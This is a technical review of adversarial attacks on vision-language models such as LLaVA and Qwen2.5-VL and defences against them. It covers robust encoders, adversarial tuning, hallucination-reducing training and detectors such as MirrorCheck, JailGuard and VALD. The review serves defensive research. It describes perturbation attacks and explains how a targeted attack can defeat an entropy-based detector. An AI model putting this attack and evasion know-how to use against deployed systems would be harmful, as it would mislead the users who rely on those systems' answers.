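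AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, two large encoders adversarially pretrained on web-scale collections of captioned pictures, did well on this test. Encoders adversarially trained only on ImageNet did badly, and in the 2025 version of the test, Malik and colleagues found that two of them fell below 60% robust accuracy on every dataset. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G also scored well under attack inside LLaVA, where the one ImageNet-only encoder the team tried scored badly.

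Three encoders are weak evidence that the test predicts how well an encoder will work in LLaVA. The test also gives limited support to the team's main conclusion, that training on captioned pictures matters and scale alone is not enough. The encoders that failed had seen neither captions nor billions of pictures, so the lack of either could explain the failure. Testing an encoder adversarially pretrained on billions of uncaptioned pictures would separate the two explanations.

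Comparing two AdvXL models gives better evidence that captions help. AdvXL-H had a final round of adversarial training on ImageNet labels that AdvXLCLIP-H did not. On clean TextVQA questions, which require reading, AdvXL-H scored 21.0% and AdvXLCLIP-H 42.3%. Under the ensemble attack at 8/255, their caption averages were 32.9 and 44.2. Training on 1,000 labels after training on captions lowered both scores, much as TeCoA's training on class names harmed CLIP.

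The main results are averages over two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets. The attack is the ensemble at 8/255.

| LLaVA version | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary CLIP, adversarial tuning | 54.8 | under 1 | 36.6% | under 1% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
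| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial tuning | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

With encoders of equal size, AdvXLCLIP-L still beats FARE by 28.5 points on attacked captions. Wang and colleagues' gap was 37.1 points, so their larger encoder probably explains only a modest part of it. However, Malik and colleagues call FARE a "plug-and-play" defence, meaning one that developers swap into a finished model, yet describe the whole table as the result of LLaVA's standard training. If LLaVA adapted to AdvXLCLIP-L but not to FARE, that adaptation accounts for some of the 28.5 points.

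Adversarial tuning then adds 1.9 points on captions and 4.3 percentage points on questions. The caption gain alone might be chance, since each dataset contributes only 500 pictures. A small real gain still seems likely, because the tuned model led by three to four points on COCO at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and it held up about as well against attacks from outside the APGD family.

Tuning may lower scores on clean images more than Malik and colleagues report. They give a fall in the average captioning score from 96.1 to 92.1, but their scores for the two captioning datasets, 112.8 and 64.8, average 88.8. On those numbers, tuning lowers the captioning score by 7.3 points on clean images and raises it by 1.9 on attacked ones, a trade-off few developers would accept. On questions, it lowers the score by 2.4 percentage points on clean images and raises it by 4.3 on attacked ones, which is a better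 trade-off where attacks are common.

In both teams' tests, tuning improves answers to questions more than it improves captions. One explanation is that the training data in this stage is questions with answers. Another is that a model that has learned to rely less on a damaged picture can guess a likely answer, such as "yes" or "white", and often be right, whereas a guessed caption rarely scores well. Neither team tested for such guessing. On POPE, tuning raised the mean score from 83.4 to 84.8 in Malik and colleagues' tests, where ordinary CLIP scored 86.4, but the questions used clean pictures, so the scores are little evidence of how the model behaves under attack.

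### Why the tuning ruins an ordinary model

The tuning only makes an ordinary LLaVA worse. In Malik and colleagues' tests, the model's average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and it gained no robustness. Even against the weaker single-caption attack at 4/255, the budget used in training, its caption score fell from 9.6 to 3.3. Wang and colleagues tried the same thing and report "a completely crashed model", but give no figures.

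A likely reason is that the encoder gives the language model nothing reliable to learn from. An attack on ordinary CLIP can move the vectors for a picture of horses close to those for giraffes. The training then pairs giraffe-like vectors with the answer "horses", and it can't correct the vectors because the encoder is frozen. If attacked vectors can end up almost anywhere, they carry little information about the right answer, and the language model does better by relying on the question and on common words.

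With AdvXLCLIP-L, the attack moves the vectors much less, so they still mostly point to horses and the language model has something to correct. Malik and colleagues similarly suggest that adversarial training on fragile features destabilises the link between vision and language. The damaged model still made some use of the pictures, since it scored 77.4 on clean COCO captions, far above the roughly 3 that shuffled captions earn.

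Both teams' training formulas use only attacked pictures. Mixing in clean ones might have prevented the drop in scores on clean pictures, but it probably wouldn't have made the model robust.

Malik and colleagues call robust visual features a "strict prerequisite" for this kind of training. That is fair for a short round of tuning, but FARE shows that a different kind of brief training can give ordinary CLIP some robustness. FARE trains the encoder to match a fixed target, the original clean vector, whereas the target in adversarial tuning is a set of words, and the projection layer and language model that turn vectors into words are changing at the same time. This may be why adversarial tuning can fail even when the encoder is trainable. Both teams compared ordinary CLIP with encoders from web-scale adversarial pretraining. Starting from FARE, whose robustness lies between the two, would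 show how robust an encoder has to be before the tuning helps.

### Should the encoder change during tuning?

Wang and colleagues update the encoder and report gains, but Malik and colleagues tested training with and without encoder updates and advise against them. Under the ensemble attack, their tuned model averaged 43.5 on captions with the encoder frozen. When they trained the encoder too, the average fell to 35.1, below the 41.6 of the model without adversarial tuning, though clean scores were slightly higher. They conclude that tuning the encoder erodes the robust features it learned in pretraining, and that only the projection layer and the language model should change.

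The strength of the training attack doesn't explain the disagreement. Δ²LLaVA⁴ used three PGD steps at 4/255, as Malik and colleagues' models did, and its caption average at 8/255 rose from 60.5 to 63.5 when its encoder was allowed to change. The learning rate is a more likely explanation, because one-twentieth of the normal rate may be slow enough to preserve what the encoder learned earlier. ΔCLIP also finished its pretraining at 8/255, so it may have had more robustness than it needed.

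The two results don't necessarily conflict. Wang and colleagues updated the encoder in both of their tuned models and compared them with an untuned one. Their gains show that updating the encoder slowly can be harmless, but freezing it might have worked even better. Malik and colleagues compared freezing with updating directly, so freezing is the safer choice for now.

They also tried attacking the pictures in LLaVA's earlier training stage, which trains only the projection layer. This changed little. Under the ensemble attack, captions scored 42.0 instead of 43.5, and questions scored 30.7% instead of 30.2%.

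### What it costs

Pretraining the encoder takes by far the most compute, but only one team has to do it. Malik and colleagues downloaded publicly available robust encoders. A developer who does the same still has to run LLaVA's training with the new encoder, because its vectors differ from CLIP's.

A drawback of public robust encoders is that attackers can download them too. Malik and colleagues found that whether an altered picture fools another model depends mostly on the encoder. Pictures built against one family of encoders often fooled models that used the same family but had limited effect on others, even when all the models shared a language model. At present, images built against ordinary CLIP would be less effective against a model with AdvXLCLIP-L. In a test with 100 pictures, altered at 16/255 to fool five ordinary vision models, the two AdvXLCLIP encoders beat the nearest robust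 competitor by 10 to 12 percentage points at naming the main object. This advantage could shrink if many products adopted the same robust encoder.

The tuning is practical at this scale. Δ²LLaVA⁸ took about a day and a half on 32 A5000 GPUs, or roughly 1,150 GPU-hours. Without the five PGD steps per update, the same tuning would take perhaps a sixth of that. Using one step instead of five would save most of the extra time but lose some of the benefit. In Malik and colleagues' tests, models trained with one step scored 42.1 on attacked captions and 27.3% on attacked questions, while those trained with three steps scored 43.5 and 30.2%. Five steps did slightly worse than three, at 42.7 and 29.8%. A stronger training attack should not lower robustness, so differences of about a point may be noise.

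The robust encoder is the better choice for a developer with a limited budget. It gives nearly all of the gain on captions and most of the gain on questions, with little loss of clean performance. Adversarial tuning makes more sense where attackers can make large changes to the image and a sentence they force the model to produce would do serious harm.

### Do the results hold beyond LLaVA?

Both teams' evidence for adversarial tuning comes from LLaVA-1.5, a design from 2023. Malik and colleagues also put their robust encoder into OpenFlamingo-7B, which uses a different language model and passes image features to it differently. The encoder beat both ordinary CLIP and FARE there, but the team did not use adversarial tuning in that test. They also report the average of clean and attacked scores, so the size of the robustness gain is unclear. Wang and colleagues leave architectures that don't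 use CLIP to future work.

AdPO's results on Qwen2.5-VL suggest that hardening an encoder can help in a newer model too. Newer models don't seem to become robust without such training. When Zini and colleagues attacked four open models through the encoder alone, the models misdescribed most pictures.

Scaling up could be harder than the LLaVA results suggest. LLaVA's multimodal training is short, so multiplying its computation by four or six is tolerable. The same multiplier would add far more computation for a model that sees many more pictures during training. Replacing the encoder also means repeating every later stage that depends on it. Starting from a robust encoder, training normally, and attacking the pictures only in a short final stage would take less computation. Malik and colleagues' finding that the earlier stage needs no attacks suggests this could work, but it comes from one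 model with 7 billion parameters.

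## Can adversarial training make a model look at the image instead of guessing?

Training on images with altered pixels does little to reduce false answers about unaltered images. A VLM learns from its training data which objects usually appear together and which answers usually follow a question. Researchers call these expectations language priors. A model that relies on them can describe most of a kitchen correctly and still add a refrigerator that isn't there.

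An attacker can exploit a model's prior or confuse the model without optimised noise. In *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show a model that correctly locates a phone relative to a bottle but gets it wrong when a canister is nearby. A question that mentions something missing from the picture can have the same effect.

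### The logo on a missing cap

In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) built a test called HalluScope to separate these causes of error. One of its photographs shows a baseball player with a bat but, according to the team's checks, no baseball cap. The model has to say whether the picture contains a bat, a statue and a cap, and also answer a question with a false premise: "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?"

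The team chose the cap using pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two objects appear together than chance predicts:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

If bats appear in 2% of pictures and caps in 5%, they would appear together by chance in 0.1%. If they actually appear together in 1%, the ratio is 10 and the score is about 2.3. The team adds up each candidate's scores with everything in the picture, then picks the highest-ranked candidate that is absent from it.

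A rough calculation shows why the logo question is so hard. Suppose 90% of baseball pictures include a cap, so the odds of a cap are 9 to 1 before the model looks at the image. If the visual evidence is three times as likely without a cap as with one, the odds fall to 3 to 1, and a model that weighed everything correctly would still conclude that there is a cap. People also seldom ask about the logo on a cap that isn't there. If they are ten times as likely to ask the question when there is a cap, the odds rise to 30 to 1.

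A model that relies on a prior, guessing that the usual object is present, is usually right. It fails on pictures chosen because that object is missing. Training that weakens the prior could therefore lower accuracy on blurred pictures, where guessing helps.

The table shows results for 3,000 COCO photographs. The first three columns give accuracy on yes-or-no questions, and the last gives the share of false premises the model rejected, as judged by a language model.

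| Model | Object present | Unrelated object absent | Plausible object absent | False premise rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |

The last two columns concern the same absent objects in the same pictures. On at least 48% of the pictures, LLaVA correctly answered that the object was absent when asked directly, but answered as if it were present when a question assumed it was, so poor image recognition can't explain these errors.

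The lower scores for plausible objects are weaker evidence of a prior, because a cap on a distant player is harder to rule out than a statue even without a prior. Other models also labeled which objects were absent, and those labels were probably least reliable for plausible objects.

### Training against a model that edits pictures

Bao and colleagues' Adversarial Opponent Training (AOT) uses an image-editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, as the attacker and Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the defender. Unlike PGD, this attacker has its own weights and improves with training. The setup resembles a GAN, except that the developer wants to keep the defender.

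The attacker needs some preparation first. When the team asked the untrained editor for a distraction to accompany a question about a bicycle, it added a bicycle. They therefore built a data set, AOT-SFT, of paired clean and altered pictures:

1. They took pictures from VStar, a data set with questions about spatial relations, and used an image generator to extend each scene beyond its edges. They discarded results that looked artificial, looked like collages or contained extra copies of the objects in the question.
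2. They kept the pictures on which the defender answered correctly. A larger VLM proposed an object to add, away from those in the question, and the generator painted it in.
3. They kept an altered picture only if the defender now answered wrongly.

After learning from these examples, the attacker trains by reinforcement on 300 clean pictures per round. Its reward for an edit is

$$R_{\text{atk}} = \begin{cases} 1.0 & \text{if the key objects are intact and the defender is wrong twice} \\ 0.2 & \text{if the key objects are intact and the defender is right at least once} \\ 0 & \text{if a key object is damaged} \end{cases}$$

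"Intact" means a structural similarity of at least 0.3 between the old and new versions of each object in the question, where 1 means identical. This limit is loose and covers only the areas around those objects. The attacker could paint a second phone elsewhere in the picture, making the question ambiguous, and still get the full reward. The filters for the starting data rule this out, but the reward doesn't. Requiring two wrong answers also adds little, because the defender answers without random sampling and should give the same answer twice.

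The defender then trains on the new attacker's pictures. The defender's reward is 1.0 for a right answer in the requested format, 0.8 for a right answer in another format and 0 for a wrong one. The learning algorithm, DAPO, samples several answers to a question and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. If the answers are all right or all wrong, their rewards are all about average and the defender learns little. Bao and colleagues therefore use only pictures on which the defender is right in three to seven of ten attempts. When they trained on only the hardest pictures, the second-round VStar score was 73.1% instead of 77.3%.

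The team ran three rounds. HRBench tests perception in high-resolution pictures, and HallusionBench tests for visual illusions and invented content.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VStar | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K | POPE (F1) | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 64.1% | 64.9% | 77.1 | 67.5% |
| Clean pictures | 74.8% | 71.8% | 70.6% | 79.8 | 67.9% |
| A fixed set of distractions | 76.1% | 67.1% | 66.8% | 78.2 | 67.6% |
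| AOT, three rounds | 80.3% | 72.4% | 71.5% | 80.0 | 69.2% |

AOT gains 9.2 points on VStar and 8.3 on HRBench-4K, but the opponent accounts for only part of this improvement. Reinforcement learning on clean pictures alone produces more than 85% of the gain on POPE and on both versions of HRBench. The opponent helps most on VStar, where AOT leads clean training by 5.5 points. VStar is also the test most like the training pictures, and its percentages are consistent with a set of 238 questions, on which a 5.5-point lead is 13 answers.

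Results from other models are better evidence that the opponent helps. The team used the pictures made against Qwen2.5-VL to train two Qwen3-VL models and two Gemma 3 models. After the third round, all four scored 1.6 to 4.6 points higher on both VStar and HRBench-4K than the same models trained on clean data. Such a consistent gain is unlikely to be luck, though the three rounds may have involved more training than the clean-data runs.

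General ability did not fall. Scores rose from 60.3% to 61.5% on MMStar, a broad test of visual understanding, and from 81.0% to 81.4% on AI2D, a test about diagrams. The largest rise, from 20.7% to 25.3% on the university-level test MMMU, is weak evidence of improvement because guessing would score about as well. On multiple-choice IQ puzzles, the model scored 0.7% before the training, far below guessing. The scoring software probably couldn't read many of its answers, so some of the improvement may come from learning the answer format.

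These benchmarks show that the defender perceives crowded scenes better, but they contain no attacks, so they don't measure how often an attacker could still fool it. Training a new attacker against the final defender would measure that.

### Training against a prefix that hides the picture

*Look Closer! An Adversarial Parametric Editing Framework for Hallucination Mitigation in VLMs* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents ALEAHallu. This method learns a few input vectors that make a VLM neglect the image, without altering the image itself. It then changes a small part of the model until the model describes the image correctly despite these vectors.

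To find that part, the team collected two descriptions of each of 4,000 COCO photographs. One prompt asked only for visible details, and the other invited speculation. GPT-4o checked the results, and 2,091 photographs yielded a usable pair: an accurate description $y^+$ and one with errors, $y^-$. The team ran 500 pairs through the model and looked for the layer $\ell$ where the internal vectors $h$ differed most:

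$$\ell_{\text{hallu}} = \arg\max_{\ell} \big\| h_\ell^{(+)} - h_\ell^{(-)} \big\|_2$$

The method edits only the second weight matrix of that layer's feed-forward block. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, that matrix has about 45 million weights, less than 1% of the total.

A large distance shows where the model represents the two descriptions differently, but not which weights cause the errors. Internal vectors also tend to grow longer in later layers, which favours those layers regardless of what the descriptions contain, and the method did mostly pick late layers.

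The prefix $q$ consists of five learned vectors that the model receives along with the image $v$ and the ordinary prompt $x$. With the model frozen, the first stage adjusts $q$ to make the faulty description as probable as possible. The second stage keeps $q$ fixed and trains the chosen matrix $W$, starting from its original values $W_0$:

$$\min_{W} \; -\lambda \log P_W(y^+ \mid v, q, x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P_W(\cdot \mid v, x) \,\|\, P_{W_0}(\cdot \mid v, x)\big)$$

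The first term favours the accurate description despite the prefix. The KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved, so the second term keeps the model's answers to ordinary prompts close to the original ones. Unlike adversarial training with PGD, ALEAHallu computes its attack only once, so a new prefix learned against the edited model might work just as well. The team did not test this.

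The main test is CHAIR, which compares the objects in a caption with those in the picture. The table gives the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mention at least one absent object, and the share of real objects that the captions include.

| Version of LLaVA-1.5 | Captions with an invented object | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 56.4% | 69.5% |
| Unedited, prompted to focus on visible details | 45.8% | 78.5% |
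| Edited in a random layer | 55.4% | 78.4% |
| Edited with a hand-written prefix | 48.4% | 78.0% |
| ALEAHallu | 39.3% | 74.2% |

The edit reduces hallucination by 17.1 points, but a better prompt reduces it by 10.6 points without any training and leads the captions to mention more of the real objects. The choice of layer clearly matters, although another late layer would have been a fairer comparison than a random one.

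Another control suggests that the scores are noisy. Removing the first term of the loss left only the KL term, which is already zero at the start of training. Training should therefore have changed nothing, yet the share of captions with invented objects fell from 56.4% to 52.0%.

On LLaVA-NeXT, a later model, the edit lowered the share from 40.4% to 34.4%. Beam search, which keeps several candidate sentences while writing, reached 35.2% without training. The results for a third model, MiniGPT-4, are unusable as printed because the figures for its unedited version are identical to LLaVA-1.5's.

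Weaker priors should help most on POPE's adversarial questions, which ask about objects that usually accompany those in the picture. On COCO pictures, accuracy on these questions fell from 80.8% to 80.2%, while accuracy on questions about random objects rose from 84.5% to 90.7%. On another data set, A-OKVQA, accuracy on the adversarial questions rose from 73.9% to 80.2%.

The share of the model's attention on the image grew from 29.7% to 33.7%. This is consistent with the model using the image more, but attention alone doesn't prove that it does. Scores also improved on most of the ten perception tasks in MME, a general benchmark. Hu and colleagues left out its reasoning tasks, so it is unclear whether reasoning suffered.

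### Teaching the model to reject the premise

False premises can also go directly into the training data. Xu (2026) does this in *Reducing Hallucination in Vision-Language Models via Stage-wise Preference Optimization under Distribution Shift*, using a model at Meta AI built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The model first learns from a large set of examples to give short, accurate answers. It then trains with DPO on 50,000 to 120,000 pairs of answers about harder cases, including ambiguous positions, partly legible text and absent objects.

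One training picture shows a garage with dark shapes near the entrance, and the question assumes there is a car. Training favors an answer that rejects this assumption over one that accepts it. Both answers respond to the same picture and question, so DPO's derivation holds here, unlike in AdPO.

Xu also gives extra weight to long answers and pairs them with equally detailed false ones, because a more detailed answer is more likely to include something invented. Without these pairs, a model could reduce its errors by saying less.

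Three language models compared the answers of the original and trained models on about 839 varied cases. GPT-4o preferred the trained model in 32.9% of cases and the original in 24.7%, and rated most of the rest as ties. The gap was 7.2 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and 6.2 with Llama 4 Maverick. Gaps this large are unlikely to be chance, but they don't measure hallucination alone. Training also made the answers longer and richer, and the judges may have preferred them for that reason.

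Xu gives examples but no success rate for unanswerable questions and questions with false premises. In one example, the original model guessed how many pages a closed book has, while the trained model answered that the picture doesn't show it.

It is also unclear whether general ability fell. Scores on three standard benchmarks rose by about one point (on MMBench, from 79.0 to 80.1), but Xu measured them after the first stage, before the preference training.

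Khayatan and colleagues also train on pairs of this kind, giving more weight to those they estimate are more informative. They report fewer errors on false premises and no loss on general visual tests. HalluScope would be a natural test for Xu's model as well, but a model that denied every premise would score 100% on the false-premise questions. As a control, the test should also include questions with true premises, such as "What colour is the bat?" when the image shows a bat.

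### Does resistance to one adversary carry over to another?

No one appears to have tested this in either direction. Bao, Hu and Xu did not attack their trained models with optimised pixel noise. Wang and colleagues, and Malik and colleagues, ran POPE on their noise-trained models, which scored slightly below ordinary LLaVA. Neither group asked the models questions with false premises.

There is little reason to expect ALEAHallu to protect against noise, because it leaves the image encoder unchanged. A picture of horses that an attacker has altered to resemble giraffes will produce the same misleading vectors as it did before training. Relying more on the image could make the attack more effective. Suppose the model's prior favours horses over giraffes in a field by 20 to 1, and the altered vectors favour giraffes by 10 to 1. The model would say horses. If training halved the weight of the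 prior on a logarithmic scale, the prior would favour horses by only about 4.5 to 1, and the model would say giraffes.

AOT has a better chance of helping. Its attacker started with only examples of added objects, but learned by itself to remove objects, replace them and make pixel changes too faint to notice. However, the attacker learns only from whether the defender answers wrongly, while PGD follows the defender's gradients, so the attacker probably finds much weaker pixel attacks than PGD does. Bao and colleagues could check this by running APGD-Ensemble on Qwen2.5-VL before and after AOT.

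A noise-hardened encoder can give the language model accurate information about the image, but LLaVA often described a missing object even when it could correctly identify the object as absent. Testing both ΔLLaVA and LLaVA with FARE on HalluScope's questions would show whether noise training changes that, and would require no new training.

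## How can a false answer be detected after it is written?

None of these training methods stops every attack, so a defender may also want to check an answer before anyone relies on it. The defender doesn't have the original picture, but can compare the answer with the picture the model received or with the answers to slightly altered copies of that picture, or look inside the model for traces of an attack.

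### Drawing the answer and comparing pictures

If a model describes a photograph of horses as a giraffe drinking from a bucket, a picture drawn from that description won't look much like the photograph. Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, built a detector on this idea:

1. The VLM writes a text $t$ about the input picture $x$.
2. A text-to-image model $G$, such as Stable Diffusion, draws a new picture $G(t)$ from the text.
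3. An image encoder φ, usually a version of CLIP, turns both pictures into vectors, and the detector computes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$S(x) = \cos\big(\phi(x),\, \phi(G(t))\big)$$

The detector flags the input if $S$ falls below a threshold τ. If it uses several encoders, it averages their similarities first.

Even clean pictures score well below 1, because a short caption doesn't specify most of the layout and colours. When UniDiffuser was attacked, similarity averaged 0.72 for clean pictures and 0.50 for attacked ones. With one encoder, scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.93 for clean pictures and from 0.12 to 0.87 for attacked ones, so no threshold could separate the two groups completely.

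Fares and colleagues describe choosing the threshold τ that maximises the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. This requires attacked pictures as well as clean ones, and a threshold tuned on one attack may work less well on another. The rule also doesn't fit all of their detailed results. With one combination of model and encoder, the detector caught 36.8% of attacked pictures and flagged 63.6% of clean ones, a difference of −26.8 percentage points. Flagging nothing would have given a difference of zero, so the stated rule can't have picked that threshold.

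In that case, the encoder (CLIP ViT-B/32) rated attacked pictures as more similar to their drawings than clean ones were to theirs (0.81 versus 0.75). The attackers may have built their pictures against the same encoder. If an attack makes horses look like a giraffe to an encoder, the encoder will also rate them as similar to a drawing of a giraffe. This doesn't explain everything, because the same encoder was 89.5% accurate when another generator, ControlNet, made the drawings. Averaging over five encoders raised the accuracy from 36.6% to 87%.

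The table shows detection accuracy on test sets that were half clean and half attacked, so guessing would score 50%. JailGuard compares the answers a model gives for altered copies of the picture. The last column shows a simpler check, which uses CLIP to compare the picture directly with the text. The first two models wrote captions, and the others answered questions.

| Model | MirrorCheck | JailGuard | CLIP, picture against text |
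|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 95% | 81% | 59% |
| BLIP-2 | 94% | 82% | 62% |
| Img2Prompt | 90% | 83% | 56% |
| LLaVA | 85% | 85% | 52% |
| OpenFlamingo | 81% | 87% | 51% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67% | 85% | 51% |

MirrorCheck ties with JailGuard on LLaVA and does worse than it on OpenFlamingo and MiniGPT-4, although Fares and colleagues write that MirrorCheck consistently outperforms the other methods. The comparison may still favor MirrorCheck, because most of its figures match the best of 15 settings in the team's detailed results, and the team itself adapted JailGuard to this task.

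MirrorCheck's low score on MiniGPT-4 may be partly due to failed attacks. The average similarity on that model was 0.65 for clean pictures and 0.57 for attacked ones, a much smaller gap than for UniDiffuser. When an attack fails, the model gives a true answer, so the drawing matches the picture. The accuracy figure counts this as a missed attack, although the user is not harmed.

Many answers are also hard to draw. If a model answers "three" when asked how many horses there are, the image generator has almost no information about the scene. Slightly false captions are hard to detect because the generated image can closely match the original. With AdPO's encoder, one caption called a white frisbee a white plate, and a drawing of a woman with a white plate would look much like the photograph.

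Comparing the picture directly with the text did little better than guessing in these tests, though it would avoid the drawing step, which takes about a third of MirrorCheck's 15 seconds per picture. Fares and colleagues point to earlier findings that CLIP-like models mostly ignore word order and the relations between objects. That can't be the whole reason, because telling horses from a giraffe requires only the nouns. If the attackers had targeted the encoder used in this check, they would have fooled both the encoder and the VLM.

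### Asking the same question again

Another option is to ask the model the same question several times. A model that picks its words at random, according to their probabilities, will vary its answers when it is unsure. Semantic entropy measures this variation. It groups the answers by meaning, so that "two horses" and "a pair of horses" count as the same answer, and then computes

$$H = -\sum_c p(c) \ln p(c)$$

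where $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If six of ten answers mention horses and four mention giraffes, $H$ is 0.67. If all ten mean the same thing, $H$ is 0.

A targeted attack can defeat a check based on the entropy of sampled answers, even if the attacker doesn't know about the check. The attacker minimises $-\ln p(\hat{y})$, where $\hat{y}$ is the target sentence, and this raises the probability that the model produces $\hat{y}$. At a loss of 0.05, that probability is about 0.95. Ten samples will then all be the target sentence about 60% of the time, which gives an entropy of zero for a false answer.

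This follows from the attacker's loss and is not an experimental result. An attacker who stops as soon as the target becomes the most likely answer would leave more variation in the answers. An untargeted attack only makes the correct answer unlikely, so it may make the answers vary more and raise the entropy.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, used CLIP as a classifier and tested a simpler confidence measure as a baseline, the probability of each picture's most likely label. One of their attacks, Carlini–Wagner, is designed to make the wrong label lead by a set margin. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random attacked picture as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Against this attack, the baseline's AUC was between 58% and 74%, depending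 on the encoder, on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and at least 98.8% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

These results concern labels, so they are only indirect evidence about sentences. But they show that, under the same attack, confidence can be an excellent signal on one set of pictures and nearly useless on another.

### Asking about altered copies

Repeated sampling doesn't expose the attack because the model works from the same corrupted vectors each time. Slightly altering the picture changes those vectors, so JailGuard (2023) detects attacks by checking whether the model's answers to altered copies agree. It was designed to catch jailbreaks, but because it only compares answers, it can also catch false captions.

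JailGuard collects the model's answers to the picture and to several altered copies. A small language model turns each answer into a vector, and the cosine between two vectors gives the similarity $S_{i,j}$ of answers $i$ and $j$. Each answer then gets a profile $Q_i$, which lists its similarities to all the answers, itself included, scaled to add up to 1. JailGuard compares the profiles using the KL divergence:

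$$D_{i,j} = \sum_k Q_i(k) \ln \frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}$$

Suppose answers 1 and 2 both describe horses and have a similarity of 0.9, while answer 3 describes a giraffe and has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. The profiles are

$$Q_1 = \tfrac{(1,\; 0.9,\; 0.2)}{2.1} = (0.476,\, 0.429,\, 0.095)$$
$$Q_2 = \tfrac{(0.9,\; 1,\; 0.2)}{2.1} = (0.429,\, 0.476,\, 0.095)$$
$$Q_3 = \tfrac{(0.2,\; 0.2,\; 1)}{1.4} = (0.143,\, 0.143,\, 0.714)$$

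The divergence is about 0.005 between answers 1 and 2, but about 0.85 from answer 1 to answer 3 and 1.11 in the opposite direction. JailGuard flags the picture if any divergence exceeds its threshold, so one odd answer is enough. The test doesn't show which answer is false. The giraffe could come from the attack on the original picture or from a mistake about a badly cropped copy.

VALD, which Kadvil and colleagues published in February 2026, uses this test as one of four stages and then tries to repair the answer:

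1. Software makes ten altered copies of the picture using large crops, masked pixels, blur and JPEG compression. The VLM's image encoder turns the picture and the copies into vectors. If the copies are similar enough to the picture on average, the model answers as usual and the check ends.
2. Otherwise, the VLM describes the picture and each of the ten copies.
3. JailGuard's test compares the eleven descriptions. If they agree, the user gets the description of the original picture.
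4. If they disagree, a larger language model, Gemma-3-27B, writes a new description from the eleven texts. It doesn't see the picture. Its instructions are to keep what most of the descriptions share and to drop anything that only the first one mentions.

The first stage needs only clean pictures to set its threshold, and it lets about 95% of them through. The third stage lets through roughly another 1%. A picture that passes the first stage takes 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds without the defence. Going through all four stages takes 22.9 seconds, most of it spent on the extra descriptions.

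Kadvil and colleagues tested VALD on 1,000 COCO pictures with three attacks at 16/255. They used a sentence encoder to score how close each caption was in meaning to a human caption. The table gives the results for LLaVA.

| Pictures | No defence | FARE | VALD | Flagged by VALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.722 | 0.672 | 0.723 | 4.0% |
| MF-ii attack | 0.268 | 0.570 | 0.716 | 99.8% |
| MixAttack | 0.440 | 0.586 | 0.701 | 99.1% |
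| M-Attack | 0.360 | 0.517 | 0.673 | 99.5% |

VALD brought the captions nearly back to their clean quality under the first two attacks without changing LLaVA's weights. The comparison with FARE is less informative. FARE was trained at 4/255, so 16/255 is far outside its range. At 8/255, M-Attack left FARE's score at 0.671, practically the same as on clean pictures. VALD scored 0.702, but its lead comes entirely from FARE's lower quality on clean input. The attackers also did not design their pictures to get past VALD.

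VALD missed more attacks on a newer model, Qwen3-VL-4B, flagging 91.2% of MixAttack pictures. Kadvil and colleagues argue that the missed pictures are mostly failed attacks, and their results support this. Skipping the repair on the missed pictures lowered the score by 0.001 points, compared with the drop of about 0.012 expected if they had been described as badly as the average attacked picture.

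Even a weak attack can add a false detail that could matter to some users, though. In one of the team's examples, the description changed from a man standing in a field with two cows to a man with an apple in his hand and a cow behind him.

### What the repair keeps and what it loses

One attacked picture showed a snow-covered bench among trees, but LLaVA described it as a coconut beauty product. The descriptions of the altered copies agreed on the bench, the snow and the trees, though one added a bird on the bench and another a green object in the tree. The final caption left out the coconut, the bird and the green object.

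This rule can also remove true details. If a real bird had been clear in only one copy, the caption would have left it out. The caption scores show no sign of a general loss. LLaVA's score rose from 0.722 to 0.733 when the team applied the repair to every clean picture. However, a score based on overall meaning may not fall when a caption omits one bird.

The majority can also be wrong. For a picture of two motorcycles with heavy added noise, the model reported three in most of the altered copies. Gemma gave three as the answer and described the mentions of two as a possible effect of cropping. The same could easily happen with errors that come from the model's biases. A model biased toward reporting a cap on every batter will probably report one in most of the copies, and the agreement between its answers will make the false answer look reliable.

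Kadvil and colleagues compared VALD with SmoothVLM, an older defence that picks one caption at random from the largest group of matching captions. With its usual random pixel masking, SmoothVLM scored 0.679 under the MF-ii attack. It scored 0.703 with VALD's mixture of alterations, and VALD itself scored 0.716. Against that attack, changing the alterations therefore improved the score more than having a language model write a new caption.

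Adding more copies improves VALD's results only up to a point. Under M-Attack, its score rose from 0.398 with two copies to 0.673 with ten, then fell to 0.640 with twelve. The team suggests that when more captions share the same mistake, the language model stops treating it as an exception.

### Why altered copies expose an attack

The encoder still represents a slightly blurred photograph of horses as horses, but the effect of an attack is less stable under small changes to the image. Malik and colleagues added random noise to clean and attacked COCO pictures before LLaVA processed them. The same noise moved the vectors of attacked pictures much further than those of clean ones.

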